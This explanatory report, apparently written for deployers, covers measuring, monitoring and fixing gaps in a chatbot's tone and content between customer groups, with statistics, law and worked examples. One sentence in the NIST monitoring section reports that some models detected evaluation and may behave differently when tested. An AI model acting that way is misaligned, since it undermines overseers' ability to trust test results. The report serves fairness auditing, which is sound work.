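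| Answers per version | Requests | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 1,568 |
| 2 | 490 | 1,960 |
| 5 | 314 | 3,140 |

When plenty of real requests are available, using more of them is more efficient than repeating each one many times. Two answers per version are enough for the null test. More repeats make sense for scarce requests, such as those about dangerous batteries.

The comparison with adaptation off needs a larger sample because it subtracts one noisy gap from another. If the two gaps are independent and equally variable, their difference has twice the variance of either one, so the test needs twice as many requests, 1,568 instead of 784 in the first row. Each request also needs four answers instead of two.

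The sample size in these formulas is the number of independent requests. Ten paraphrases of the laptop question don't count as ten, because a quirk in how the chatbot handles laptop returns would affect all of them. Miller found that accounting for related questions tripled the margin of error on one reading test. The simplest fix is to average the paraphrases' scores and count them as one request. Similarly, a test with one name per group can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of a particular name, such as "Ashley", so each request should get names drawn at random from a long list.

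Adding requests to the test usually helps more than making the judge more consistent. When Kaplan's classifier scored the same 600 replies twice, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time, and it caused only 2% to 16% of the variability in his comparisons. However, a larger sample doesn't correct errors that the judge makes consistently.

### Deciding whether a gap is tolerable

The shop will probably test several measures, groups and cues, and some gaps will look significant by chance, as in the career-advice study with its 224 comparisons. A Bonferroni correction guards against this but can miss real gaps. Two alternatives are less strict:

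- **Holm's method** starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. It compares the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%.
- **The Benjamini-Hochberg method** limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps it flags. With five tests, the cutoffs are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 from the smallest p-value to the largest. It finds the largest p-value that meets its cutoff and flags it along with all smaller ones.

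Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.035 and 0.20. Bonferroni flags two gaps, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg four. Benjamini-Hochberg seems a reasonable choice for an early search, when a false alarm leads only to a second look. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library that applies either method to every comparison, including those the tester might prefer not to report.

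Statistical significance isn't enough to decide whether to launch, because a large test can detect gaps too small to matter and a small test can miss serious ones. A deployer can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a gap larger than a preset limit in either direction. The tester usually calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap and accepts the product only if the whole interval lies within the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the test checks each direction separately at the 5% level.

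Suppose the shop decides to tolerate a gap of up to half a grade in either direction. The figures below are again invented.

| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.36 | Real but within the limit |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.21 to 0.61 | Undecided |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.54 to 0.86 | Over the limit |

An ordinary significance test would flag the first gap but not the second, even though the second could be larger than the shop will accept. The shop would need about six times as many requests to reduce the second gap's standard error to 0.10.

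*NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found a detectable difference between the languages in four of the 12 models it tested for equivalence. These models still passed because all the differences were at most 4.8 percentage points and the limit was 10. A Korean speaker might reasonably find that limit too generous. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), an evaluation of an audio detector, uses a much stricter standard, with 99% intervals and a limit of 2 points. The paper notes that even a random split into two halves of 1,280 samples can produce intervals too wide to pass.

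A strict limit therefore needs a large sample. If the true gap is zero, a test needs about 860 pairs to have an 80% chance of showing that the gap is within 0.1 standard deviations. If the true gap is half that limit, the test needs about 2,500 pairs. For content, suppose the chatbot includes the file warning in 95% of its answers to both groups. Showing that the rates differ by no more than 2 points would take about 2,000 pairs.

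If the shop will launch only when every gap passes its equivalence test, it doesn't need to correct for multiple tests. A product whose gap exceeds the limit on even one measure has at most a 5% chance of passing that measure's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing them all. Extra measures make it harder for a good product to pass, which is a reason to keep the list short.

No published result establishes how large a style gap deployers should allow. A deployer could set a limit by showing customers pairs of answers that differ by known amounts and finding the smallest difference that affects whether they can follow the instructions or feel respected. The limit could be fairly loose for word count and much tighter for missing warnings. It should apply to each group separately, since an average over all customers could hide a large gap for a small group.

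The shop should write down the limits, measures, groups and cues before it sees any results. Even Kaplan, whose paper calls for stricter measurement standards, acknowledges that he fixed neither of his equivalence limits before taking the measurements. A shop close to launch will be more tempted to decide that whatever gap it found is small enough.

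## How should a deployer monitor style after launch?

If the electronics shop's chatbot passes its tests and goes live in January, the results may be out of date by June. The model's maker may have replaced the model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's default in May 2026. A regular customer's account may hold notes from twenty real chats, while each test account held notes from one scripted chat. Customers may also write differently by then, since people who find that three-word questions work tend to stop writing full sentences.

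In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on such problems with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) combines the participants' comments with a review of 87 papers. Participants found it hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases, and they asked how to record changes in people's behavior as they use a system. According to the report, some models have also detected when someone was evaluating them, so they may behave differently in a test. The shop can't leave monitoring to the model's maker, because makers usually don't know how a deployer's customers use the model unless the deployer tells them.

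A launch test also misses most of what happens after the first message. The shop can't replay a whole chat under another name, because the customer's later messages depend on the chatbot's earlier answers.

### Replaying recent first messages

The shop can still repeat OpenAI's name test each month. It would draw recent first messages, remove personal details, and send them to a copy of the product under different names or with different stored notes. The copy must have no connection to the shop's real systems, or a replayed "please refund me" might trigger a refund. Eloundou and colleagues suggest this use, since the method works for any deployed model that receives users' names.

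Deployers can replay two sets of messages, a fixed set from launch and a fresh sample. If a style gap between groups widens in both, the model or the product has probably changed. If it widens only in the fresh sample, the more likely cause is that customers are asking about different things.

Replays miss the same things as the original test, and removing personal details creates further problems. If the software deletes "I'm a mum of three" from a message, the replay lacks a cue that the live chatbot received. If the software misses the "Robert" at the end of an email, the chatbot gets a message signed "Robert" under Ashley's name.

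### Leaving adaptation off for some customers

To cover later turns, the shop can turn the adaptation features off for a random 5% of customers and compare their chats with everyone else's. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, and any later difference includes customers' reactions to the style. The shop should assign whole customers instead of single messages so that the chatbot's voice doesn't change in the middle of a chat. Customers who have asked for a style should get it in either group.

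The weakness of this method is the size of the smallest group. Suppose 10,000 customers from group A and 2,000 from group B use the chatbot in a month, and the grade levels of their answers have a standard deviation of 3. With adaptation off for 5% of each group, the effect of adaptation on the gap has a standard error of:

3 × √(1/9,500 + 1/500 + 1/1,900 + 1/100) = 0.34 grades

The shop would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.94 grades (2.8 × 0.34). It would miss the 0.6-grade effect from the pre-launch example more often than not. About four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the 100 customers in group B with adaptation off, so adding more customers from group A would hardly help. Turning adaptation off for 20% of customers or waiting a few months would lower the detectable effect to about 0.5 grades.

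### Tracking ordinary traffic

Most monitoring will consist of scoring the answers customers get. A script can track length, grade level, formality and hedges for each customer segment, along with rates of refusals, follow-up questions and complaints.

Segments often differ because their members ask about different things. Suppose answers about returns average grade 6 and answers about warranties average grade 8, whoever asks. If 85% of group A's questions and 50% of group B's are about returns, group A's answers will average grade 6.3 and group B's 7.0. The chart will show a gap of 0.7 grades even though the chatbot treats both groups alike. The shop can remove this gap by calculating each group's average within each task and then giving the tasks the same weights for both groups. It shouldn't also adjust for the reading level of the customers' own messages, because that would remove the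 effect of mirroring, which is one of the things it wants to see.

A follow-up question can suggest that the answer was unclear, as in "What counts as proof of purchase?", or that it was clear, as in "Great, can I return the charger too?" The deployer should therefore have an LLM judge sort follow-up questions into these two types before counting them.

Complaints are harder still to interpret. One workshop participant told NIST that customers are likely to ignore automated surveys, or to respond only when they are unhappy. People may also fail to report a problem because reporting takes effort or they don't know they can. A segment with few complaints may be satisfied, or its members may have given up on the chatbot and phoned the shop instead.

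Participants also raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being useful once people are under pressure to improve it. A team that has to close a gap in grade level could do so without helping anyone, just by using longer words in one group's answers.

### When should a change raise an alert?

Style scores vary from week to week even when nothing has changed. A control chart, a tool from factory quality control, shows how much variation is normal. It plots each week's score around the usual level, with limits three standard errors above and below. If nothing has changed, a score falls outside these limits about once in 370 weeks, so a deployer watching 40 charts would get a false alert about every nine weeks. With limits at two standard errors, the deployer would get nearly two false alerts a week, and staff would soon ignore them.

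Wide limits are slow to detect a small but lasting change. If a gap widens by one standard error and stays there, a reading crosses the limit after 44 weeks on average. A cumulative sum chart is faster because it adds up small deviations:

C = the larger of 0 and (last week's C + z − 0.5)

Here z is the number of standard errors by which this week's gap exceeds its usual level. If the shop raises an alert when C passes 4, it detects the same change after about eight weeks on average and raises a false alert about once every 335 weeks.

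Suppose the shop compares its answers to casual writers with its answers to formal writers. In the first months after launch, answers to casual writers were 0.30 grades simpler. With about 1,250 answers per group each week, the weekly gap has a standard error of 0.12, so the upper limit on an ordinary control chart is 0.66. The model's maker releases an update just before week 3.

| Week | Gap (grades) | z | C |
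|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

No single week comes near 0.66, but C passes 4 in week 6. The average gap since the update is about 0.5 grades, the limit the shop set before launch. That average probably overstates the change a little, because an alert is more likely after a run of readings that were high by chance.

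The staff first check whether the new model's greater use of bulleted lists has distorted the grade level, but correcting for this barely changes the gap. They then rerun the same matched casual and formal requests used in the launch test. The gap there has also grown, from 0.3 to 0.5, so the update is the likely cause.

Finally, they take 400 answers about returning laptops for each group and check the content. The warning about personal files appears in 380 answers to formal writers (95%) and 352 answers to casual writers (88%), a difference of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 3 to 11). If the shop's limit for missing warnings is 2 points, this is much more urgent than the reading level, which raised the alert. A shop that has the resources should also chart the warnings directly.

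A control chart only detects change, so it can miss a gap that was unfair from the start. If the chatbot launched with a gap of two grades, two grades would be the chart's normal level. The shop therefore also needs the fixed limits from its launch test. It shouldn't recalculate the normal level every month, because then a gap that grows slowly will never raise an alert.

The workshop participants wanted thresholds of this kind, but one complained that the plan is often unclear once someone finds an anomaly. The shop should decide in advance who investigates an alert, how soon, and who may roll back an update.

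### Grouping customers without knowing who they are

The example groups customers by how they write because the shop can see that. The shop may know some customers' gender or age from a sign-up form, but it rarely knows their race, education or class. Rao and colleagues list this as a general gap in monitoring, because deployers need to know who uses a system without collecting information that identifies people.

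The most direct method is a voluntary survey, in which people knowingly describe themselves. But few people answer, and those who do may be unusual. Suppose 4% of 50,000 customers respond and 5% of those belong to the group of interest. The shop then has 100 people to compare with 1,900 others, enough to detect a gap of about 0.9 grades but not one of 0.3. The survey misses customers who left because the chatbot annoyed them. The shop also has to keep the answers away from the chatbot, because if they ended up in customers' profiles, they would give the model a strong new cue about those customers' groups.

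Inferring groups from names or addresses covers nearly everyone, but it mislabels many people, and this usually makes gaps look smaller. Suppose 80% of the customers whom the shop labels as group A belong to it, as do 10% of those whom it labels as group B. If the true gap is 0.5 grades and the errors have nothing to do with how the chatbot treats people, the shop will measure:

measured gap = true gap × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.35 grades

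An analyst who knew the error rates could divide the measured gap by 0.7 to recover the true gap. But if the chatbot itself reacts to names, a Black customer called Emily gets the same answers as a White customer called Emily. The measured gap between the two sets of names is then larger than the gap between the actual groups, and dividing by 0.7 inflates it further. If the analyst uses addresses instead, and 70% of a district's residents belong to one group, giving everyone there that label is wrong for the other 30%, and any gap may reflect the district's income rather than group membership.

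Inferring race is also the most intrusive option. The shop would create a record of each customer's supposed race, which customers never provided and might resent, and the record could leak. Having a language model guess from the chats would be no better, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that models guess most attributes poorly from real chats.

A third way is to group customers by features of their writing, such as hedging, missing capitals, nonstandard grammar or spelling errors. This needs no demographic data and fits the finding that wording changed the style of GPT-4's emails while sign-off names did not. But it can't show which demographic groups are disadvantaged, because hedging, for example, doesn't reliably distinguish women from men. It also carries a privacy risk, since a dialect label can reveal someone's ethnicity.

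The shop can use a small survey to estimate how common a writing style is in each group of customers. Suppose 30% of customers who speak English as a second language write in a certain way, compared with 10% of native speakers. If customers who write that way miss the file warning 7 percentage points more often than other customers, second-language speakers will miss it about 1.4 points more often than native speakers (7 × the 0.2 difference between the groups). This assumes that the chatbot responds only to the writing, which the shop could check with replays.

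For an ordinary shop, the best plan is probably to track writing features continuously, run a survey once or twice a year, and replay conversations with invented names instead of guessing the race of real customers.

### Letting a model read the chats

Script-based scores can't show whether an answer was condescending, and customers may not want staff to read their chats to find out. The deployer can instead have a language model read the chats and report only totals. OpenAI did this in its name study, in which GPT-4o gave the researchers trends but not the chats. Before publication, the researchers also checked that the names of tasks and features were too generic to identify anyone.

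A shop could have a model record the task, the tone and any missing warnings for each chat, then report weekly counts by segment. It should suppress small counts, because a statistic such as "One customer at the Leeds store who writes in Polish-influenced English complained about a refund" identifies somebody. But hiding every count below, say, 20 would also hide the small groups most likely to go unnoticed. Anthropic's developers call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity in Clio, their tool for finding patterns in chats. According to Rao and colleagues, they also concede that Clio can't definitively determine what a user intended and that its findings may not apply to other systems.

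The method doesn't remove the privacy risk. Automatic filters for personal information can miss sensitive material, such as sexual storytelling, that contains no name or address. If another company owns the analyzing model, the shop is also sending its customers' chats to that company.

A judge model's errors are harder to notice when nobody reads the chats, and OpenAI checked its judge on public chats, which may differ from private ones. A shop could ask a few hundred customers to let staff read their chats, then compare the staff's ratings with the model's.

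OpenAI has published the most detailed practice of this kind. When it made the name test a standard evaluation, it said the method would inform deployment decisions and described it as a way to track changes over time. But its published results are snapshots of particular models. Results from replayed first messages or a fixed set of test requests don't show how style gaps develop in live traffic as memories build up.

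### What laws and official guidance require

As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the new laws in Colorado and California require a deployer to monitor an ordinary chatbot's tone for differences between groups. The main sources are the AI Act as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (the Digital Omnibus), Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, and California's privacy regulations on automated decisions.

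| Rule | Date | Does it reach an ordinary chatbot? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: deployers monitor their systems (Article 26) | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products | No, high-risk uses only |
| EU: providers run post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Guidance due by September 2, 2027 | No, high-risk uses only |
| EU: use of sensitive data to detect bias (Article 4a) | In force | Yes, but as a permission |
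| EU: staff training and telling users that they are talking to an AI (Articles 4 and 50) | In force | Yes, but not its tone |
| Colorado: automated decisions (SB 26-189) | January 1, 2027 | Usually not |
| Colorado: conversational AI (HB 26-1263) | January 1, 2027 | It covers chatbots, but not bias in tone |
| California: automated decisions | January 1, 2027 | Only if it makes significant decisions |

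#### The European Union

High-risk uses under the AI Act include screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and deciding who gets public benefits. Deployers of such systems will have to monitor them according to instructions from the provider (the company that put the system on the market) and report risks to it. The provider must collect data on how the system performs in use. Even in high-risk systems, tone matters mainly if it threatens someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, for example if a hiring chatbot's manner drives away applicants from one ethnic group.

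The shop's returns chatbot isn't a high-risk system. The shop must still support its staff's knowledge of AI, which in practice means documenting training and awareness programs, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Article 4a matters more for measuring bias. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. Until July 2026, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. That permission now also covers deployers and other AI systems. While the change was still a proposal, the EU's data protection bodies recommended limiting this use to what is strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text includes that limit.

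The conditions are strict enough that a shop could rarely use the permission to study tone:

- The bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. A gap of 0.3 grades almost certainly doesn't qualify, but missing safety warnings might.
- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, must be unable to do the job. If replays with invented names can find the gap, the shop has little reason to use customers' real ethnicity.
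- No other party may receive or access the data, which seems to rule out sending chats labeled by ethnicity to another company's model for analysis.
- The shop must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The article expressly creates no duty to look for bias. Gender and age aren't on the list of specially protected data, so ordinary data protection rules govern their use. A voluntary survey can also rely on people's explicit consent.

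#### Colorado and California

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers technology that materially influences "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and health care. It exempts systems that answer consumers' questions in ordinary language if they are not intended or marketed for such decisions and a use policy forbids using them that way. A chatbot that handles returns would be exempt if it had such a policy.

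Under Colorado's new law, a deployer that isn't exempt must notify consumers, explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, offer human review where commercially reasonable, and keep records for at least three years. None of these duties requires comparing groups. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination in the state's 2024 AI act, which never took effect. Its only rule about language is that explanations of adverse outcomes must be in plain language and reasonably accessible to people with disabilities or limited English. It doesn't cover the routine communication of decisions, so a bank's chatbot could apparently word loan refusals more curtly for some customers than for others without breaking this law, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

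The start date could still move. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, might delay the law. The state's draft rules of October 6 keep the start date at January 1, 2027. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), says the attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but objects that the promise doesn't bind the office.

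Colorado's separate chatbot law, HB 26-1263, covers disclosure, minors, suicide protocols, false representation and annual reports, according to a fiscal note by the Colorado General Assembly (2026). It also requires operators to estimate users' ages. An operator could use those estimates to monitor how the chatbot's style varies with age, as far as privacy law allows.

California's rules are narrower than Colorado's in one respect. They apply only when a system makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, and only to businesses above certain revenue or data-use thresholds (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

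#### NIST

NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends monitoring systems in use and evaluating them for bias, a recommendation broad enough to include a chatbot's tone. The 2026 report on monitoring sets no duties, style measures or thresholds. It lists what practitioners don't yet know how to do, including how to tell whether an adverse event disproportionately affects certain groups.

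## What can a deployer do when it finds a gap?

The remedy has to fit the cause. Removing customers' names from the system prompt, for example, won't help if the chatbot reacts to hedges.

### Finding the cause first

The electronics shop should fix gaps in content first, because a missing warning can hurt customers while staff are still investigating. If customers who write casually get the file warning less often, the shop can roll back the update. It can also add a fixed sentence about files to every answer on returning laptops, so that the warning no longer depends on the model.

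Next, comparing answers with adaptation on and off shows whether the shop's own features cause the gap. The shop should then find out whether the affected customers want the style they get, for example by showing them both versions of an answer without saying which one they would normally get. Their preference should usually decide when they are the readers, but it counts for less when the chatbot drafts a letter to somebody else.

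| What the shop finds | What to try first |
|---|---|
| One group's answers lack facts or warnings | Restore the content at once, whatever the cause |
| The gap disappears with adaptation off | Remove or narrow the feature that causes it |
| The gap remains, and the cue is a stated identity | Mask the identity |
| The gap remains, and the cue is the user's wording | Set the style by the reader, not the request |
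| The affected users prefer the style they get | Leave it alone and offer a setting |

### Ignoring or hiding identity

The cheapest remedy is a line in the system prompt that tells the model to ignore who the user is. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested an instruction to answer "without using or assuming any user identity, demographics, or persona". They put statements of 18 identities, such as "senior citizen", before test questions and measured how much the scores of Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 8B varied:

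disparity = average over all identities of |score for that identity − average score|

They compared this instruction with a masking method, which works as follows:

1. A program searches the request for demographic terms.
2. A language model judges whether removing each term would change the information needed for a correct answer. If in doubt, it keeps the term.
3. The model deletes the smallest clause that expresses each irrelevant term and leaves the rest of the request as it was.
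4. The chatbot answers the rewritten request.
5. As an option, a model adjusts the presentation of the finished answer to the user. If a check finds that the meaning has changed, the user gets the unadjusted answer.

"I'm a pensioner. How do I return this laptop?" would lose its first sentence, but "I'm 16. Can I buy this laptop on credit?" should keep the age because the answer may depend on it.

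| Test | What it measures | Disparity with the instruction | Disparity with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | −11% | −77% |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | −73% | −89% |
| AmbigQA | Finding every meaning of an ambiguous question | −10% | −73% |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | +32% | −57% |

The instruction was unreliable. Its one large success, on MMLU-Pro, came almost entirely from gpt-oss, whose disparity fell from 4.5 percentage points to 0.6. Llama's disparity rose slightly on the same test. The instruction nearly eliminated the effect of the real-world phrase "I was born in 1985" on Llama's accuracy, but it did not reduce the effect of "I am interning at a company".

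Masking the user's identity worked on all four tests. This is not very surprising, because without the identity all 18 users are sending the same question, so their scores should converge almost automatically. More importantly, the answers stayed good. Llama got 80.5% of TruthfulQA right with masking and 80.3% when no identity had been stated. Two of the researchers checked 500 rewritten requests and approved 98.8%. In one of the failures, the model had removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair.

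All four tests measure content, not tone. The method also handles only explicit statements, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a request full of hedges would pass through unchanged. The shop doesn't need masking for names and ages that it inserts itself, because it can leave them out of the prompt unless the task requires them.

The optional last step is more relevant to style. The researchers used it to vary the reading level between users who said they were in high school and users with a PhD, and the disparity in scores stayed low. A plain instruction to suit the explanation to the user increased the disparity on two of the three tests. A deployer that wants adaptation could therefore decide the content first and adapt the style afterwards. This would be safer for styles users requested than for reading levels guessed from their education.

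### Rewriting the request

If the cue is the wording, the deployer could have a model rewrite every request in a neutral register before the chatbot answers. Van Koevering and Field didn't test whether this works, but they raise two objections. If users do the rewriting themselves, they pay for the extra tokens, so writing in women's style costs more. If the system does it automatically, it may override styles that people chose.

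The closest test of a fix measured a model's decisions rather than its tone. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) used 500 complaints about financial companies, each written in 36 styles associated with different ages, places, education levels and classes. GPT-4o-mini decided whether the customer should get nothing, a correction or money, scored as 0, 1 or 2. College-educated styles scored 0.031 higher than high-school styles, and upper-class styles scored 0.024 higher than lower-class ones. When GPT-4o-mini first rewrote every complaint in one plain, polite style, the education gap fell by 94% and the class gap by 87%. However, the class gap in the share of complaints awarded money fell by only about half, from 0.80 to 0.42 percentage points.

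The same rewriting reversed the bias in Jev, a model that gives a probability for each outcome. Jev had slightly favored the styles of older and better-educated people, and afterwards it disfavored them by nearly as much. Rewriting also introduced errors. At least one of two LLM auditors flagged a significant change of fact in 6.5% of the rewritten complaints, though both flagged the same complaint in only 0.2%. The rewritten complaints were also less emotional, which could hide a customer's distress. Priest therefore recommends keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

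Rewriting can also remove clues about what a customer wants. Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained a small Mistral model on customers' messages to human agents to identify the purpose of each message. People write more tersely to chatbots, so the researchers took 1,357 messages sent to chatbots and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite those that scored low on grammar, politeness or variety of vocabulary to resemble the training data. This was meant to raise accuracy, but accuracy fell by 1.9% in relative terms, a small drop that may be partly chance.

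### Rewriting the answer

Alternatively, a second model could edit the chatbot's answers toward a common level of formality. Van Koevering and Field see the same danger of paternalism in this, and evidence from other kinds of editing suggests the result would be flat. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revise 300 personal stories. All three moved the texts in the same direction on 13 measures of style, including toward longer words, fewer contractions and fewer first-person pronouns. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by only 32%.

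*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern in essays, which had half as many pronouns and 14% more nouns when people wrote them with a language model. Both changes raise the formality score F. If a deployer edited every answer this way, its measured formality gap might close while everyone's drafts became stiffer.

These studies cover people's own writing. A chatbot's draft contains less personal voice, so normalizing it removes less, but some users value a casual draft and some enjoy being answered in their own slang. A deployer that normalizes answers should therefore measure the average style as well as the gap, and exempt anyone who has asked for a particular style.

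### Writing for the reader

Van Koevering and Field would rather train models to write for a document's audience. Most deployers can't do that, but they can tell the model who will read the text. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025), a review of research on writing with AI, calls this straightforward and adds that the model could reread its draft from the reader's point of view.

*CoWriter* (2026) describes a writing assistant that records a goal agreed with the user, including the audience, what those readers already know, the genre and the tone. A reviewing model then reads the document as that audience would.

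Neither paper tests whether describing the reader to the model narrows a gap between hedged and direct requests. The argument for doing so is that it addresses the cause by giving the model a better guide to tone than the request's wording. It also lets a note to a friend stay casual. The main danger is that the model stereotypes the reader instead of the user. According to the review, too much personalization to readers could amplify bias. A reader field containing "client, first contact" is safer than one containing "woman, 62".

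### Letting users choose

A style setting lets people choose the style they want without the deployer guessing who they are, but it helps only those who use it. Suppose drafts for hedged requests are 3 points less formal than drafts for other requests, and a "formal" setting removes the gap. If 20% of the people who hedge turn it on and nobody else changes anything, the average gap falls to 2.4 points. The people who would benefit most may be the least likely to look for the setting, because they never see the drafts that others get.

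Public evidence on who uses style settings is scarce, so the deployer should record their use by segment. If few people in the affected group use them, improving the default will help more than adding another menu. The deployer could also put "more formal" and "more casual" buttons next to the draft, where users can see what each does.

A setting must also work equally well for users who want polish and users who want to sound like themselves. In van Nuenen's experiment, asking models to preserve the author's voice worked well to stop them from adding dramatic phrases but less well to stop them from removing contractions. Users who want to sound like themselves may therefore get less of what they ask for than users who want polish.

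### Fixes that only the developer can make

Preference training could change how a model responds to different ways of writing. Kou and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo 2 1B, on pairs of replies with the same content. When the user wrote in dialect, the preferred reply used about as much dialect as the user's message, and the rejected reply was either in standard English or had dialect in every sentence. When the user wrote in standard English, the preferred reply was also in standard English.

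The convergence ratio for dialect features absent from the training pairs rose from 0.002 to 0.176, and users of standard English didn't get detectably more dialect. But the method failed three of the five criteria the researchers set in advance. For example, some dialect remained even when users asked for standard English. In the larger Qwen3 8B, the ratio rose by only 0.017. The researchers say that speakers of a dialect should decide whether a chatbot replies in it.

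A developer could try the same design for formality by rewarding equally formal drafts for hedged and direct requests, though nobody seems to have tested this. Training on varied ways of writing may also help. Zhang and Yu's model became 2.9% more accurate when its training data included both terse and elaborate versions of each message, but less accurate when it included only one of the two. Steering a model's activations also requires access to its internals, and it garbled the text in Van Koevering and Field's trial.

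Deployers that rent a model can send the developer their matched requests and results, stay on an older version while it is still available, or switch to another model. They should test the replacement just as thoroughly.

### A worked case

Suppose a company gives its employees an email-drafting assistant whose system prompt includes the line "Match the user's tone." One week, an alert shows that drafts for hedged requests have become less formal than drafts for direct ones. The figures below are invented.

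One employee wrote, "Maybe we could let Ms. Okafor know her delivery's sort of moved to Thursday, if that's OK?" The draft began, "Hi Ms. Okafor, just a quick heads-up that your delivery is now coming on Thursday. Sorry about the wait!" A direct request with the same facts produced a draft that began, "Dear Ms. Okafor, Your delivery will now arrive on Thursday. We apologize for the delay."

To diagnose the gap, the team first removes chatty openings such as "Happy to help!" from the scored text. This reduces the gap from 3.8 points of formality to 3.0, which is still above the company's limit of 1.5. A checklist finds the same dates, names and requests in both sets of drafts, so the team doesn't need an emergency rollback. Removing the tone-matching line reduces the gap to 1.6, so that line accounts for 1.4 points and the model's response to the wording accounts for the rest.

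The team then shows pairs of drafts to 200 employees who often hedge. For emails to clients, 72% choose the more formal draft, but for emails to teammates, 64% choose the more casual one.

The team considers two possible fixes. The quicker one replaces the tone-matching line with "Use a professional tone in every draft." The other adds a field labeled "Who will read this?" and tells the chatbot to set the tone for that reader instead of copying the tone of the request, and to follow any style the user asks for. The team tries both on 800 requests that it hasn't used to adjust the instructions, each in a hedged and a direct version.

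| Average formality (F) | Original | "Professional tone" | Reader field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, hedged request | 61.0 | 64.6 | 64.5 |
| Clients, direct request | 64.2 | 65.0 | 64.9 |
| Teammates, hedged request | 55.0 | 62.8 | 55.9 |
| Teammates, direct request | 57.8 | 63.0 | 56.3 |

Both fixes nearly close the gap. The team chooses the reader field because the professional tone makes emails to teammates almost as formal as emails to clients. A team that looked only at the gap would have chosen the professional tone, which leaves a smaller difference.

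A deployer can **retest** after a fix. With 400 pairs for each kind of reader and a standard deviation of 7 points, the standard error is 0.35. The remaining gap of 0.4 has a 90% interval from −0.2 to 1.0, which is within the limit in both directions. Checking the negative direction matters because a fix can reverse a gap, as it did in Jev.

The team repeats the test with employees' names, stored notes and requests that employees wrote themselves, since Weeber and colleagues found that different cues can lead to different conclusions. It also varies the recipients' names, which the new field has made more prominent. It then reruns the content checklist in case the new instruction has caused the drafts to omit a date or a deadline.

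Differences for individuals can be large even when the average gap is small. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 15% of the pairs will differ by more than 10 points. The team compares this share with the share for pairs of drafts produced by sending the same request twice. If the shares are similar, most of the remaining differences are random variation. If not, wording still matters for some requests, and the team looks for what those requests have in common.

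Finally, the team tests the assistant with the reader field left blank, because every request in the main retest named a reader and busy employees may skip the field. In this test, the gap is 1.7 points, slightly over the limit. The team therefore has the assistant ask "Who is this for?" before drafting an email when the request doesn't make the reader clear.
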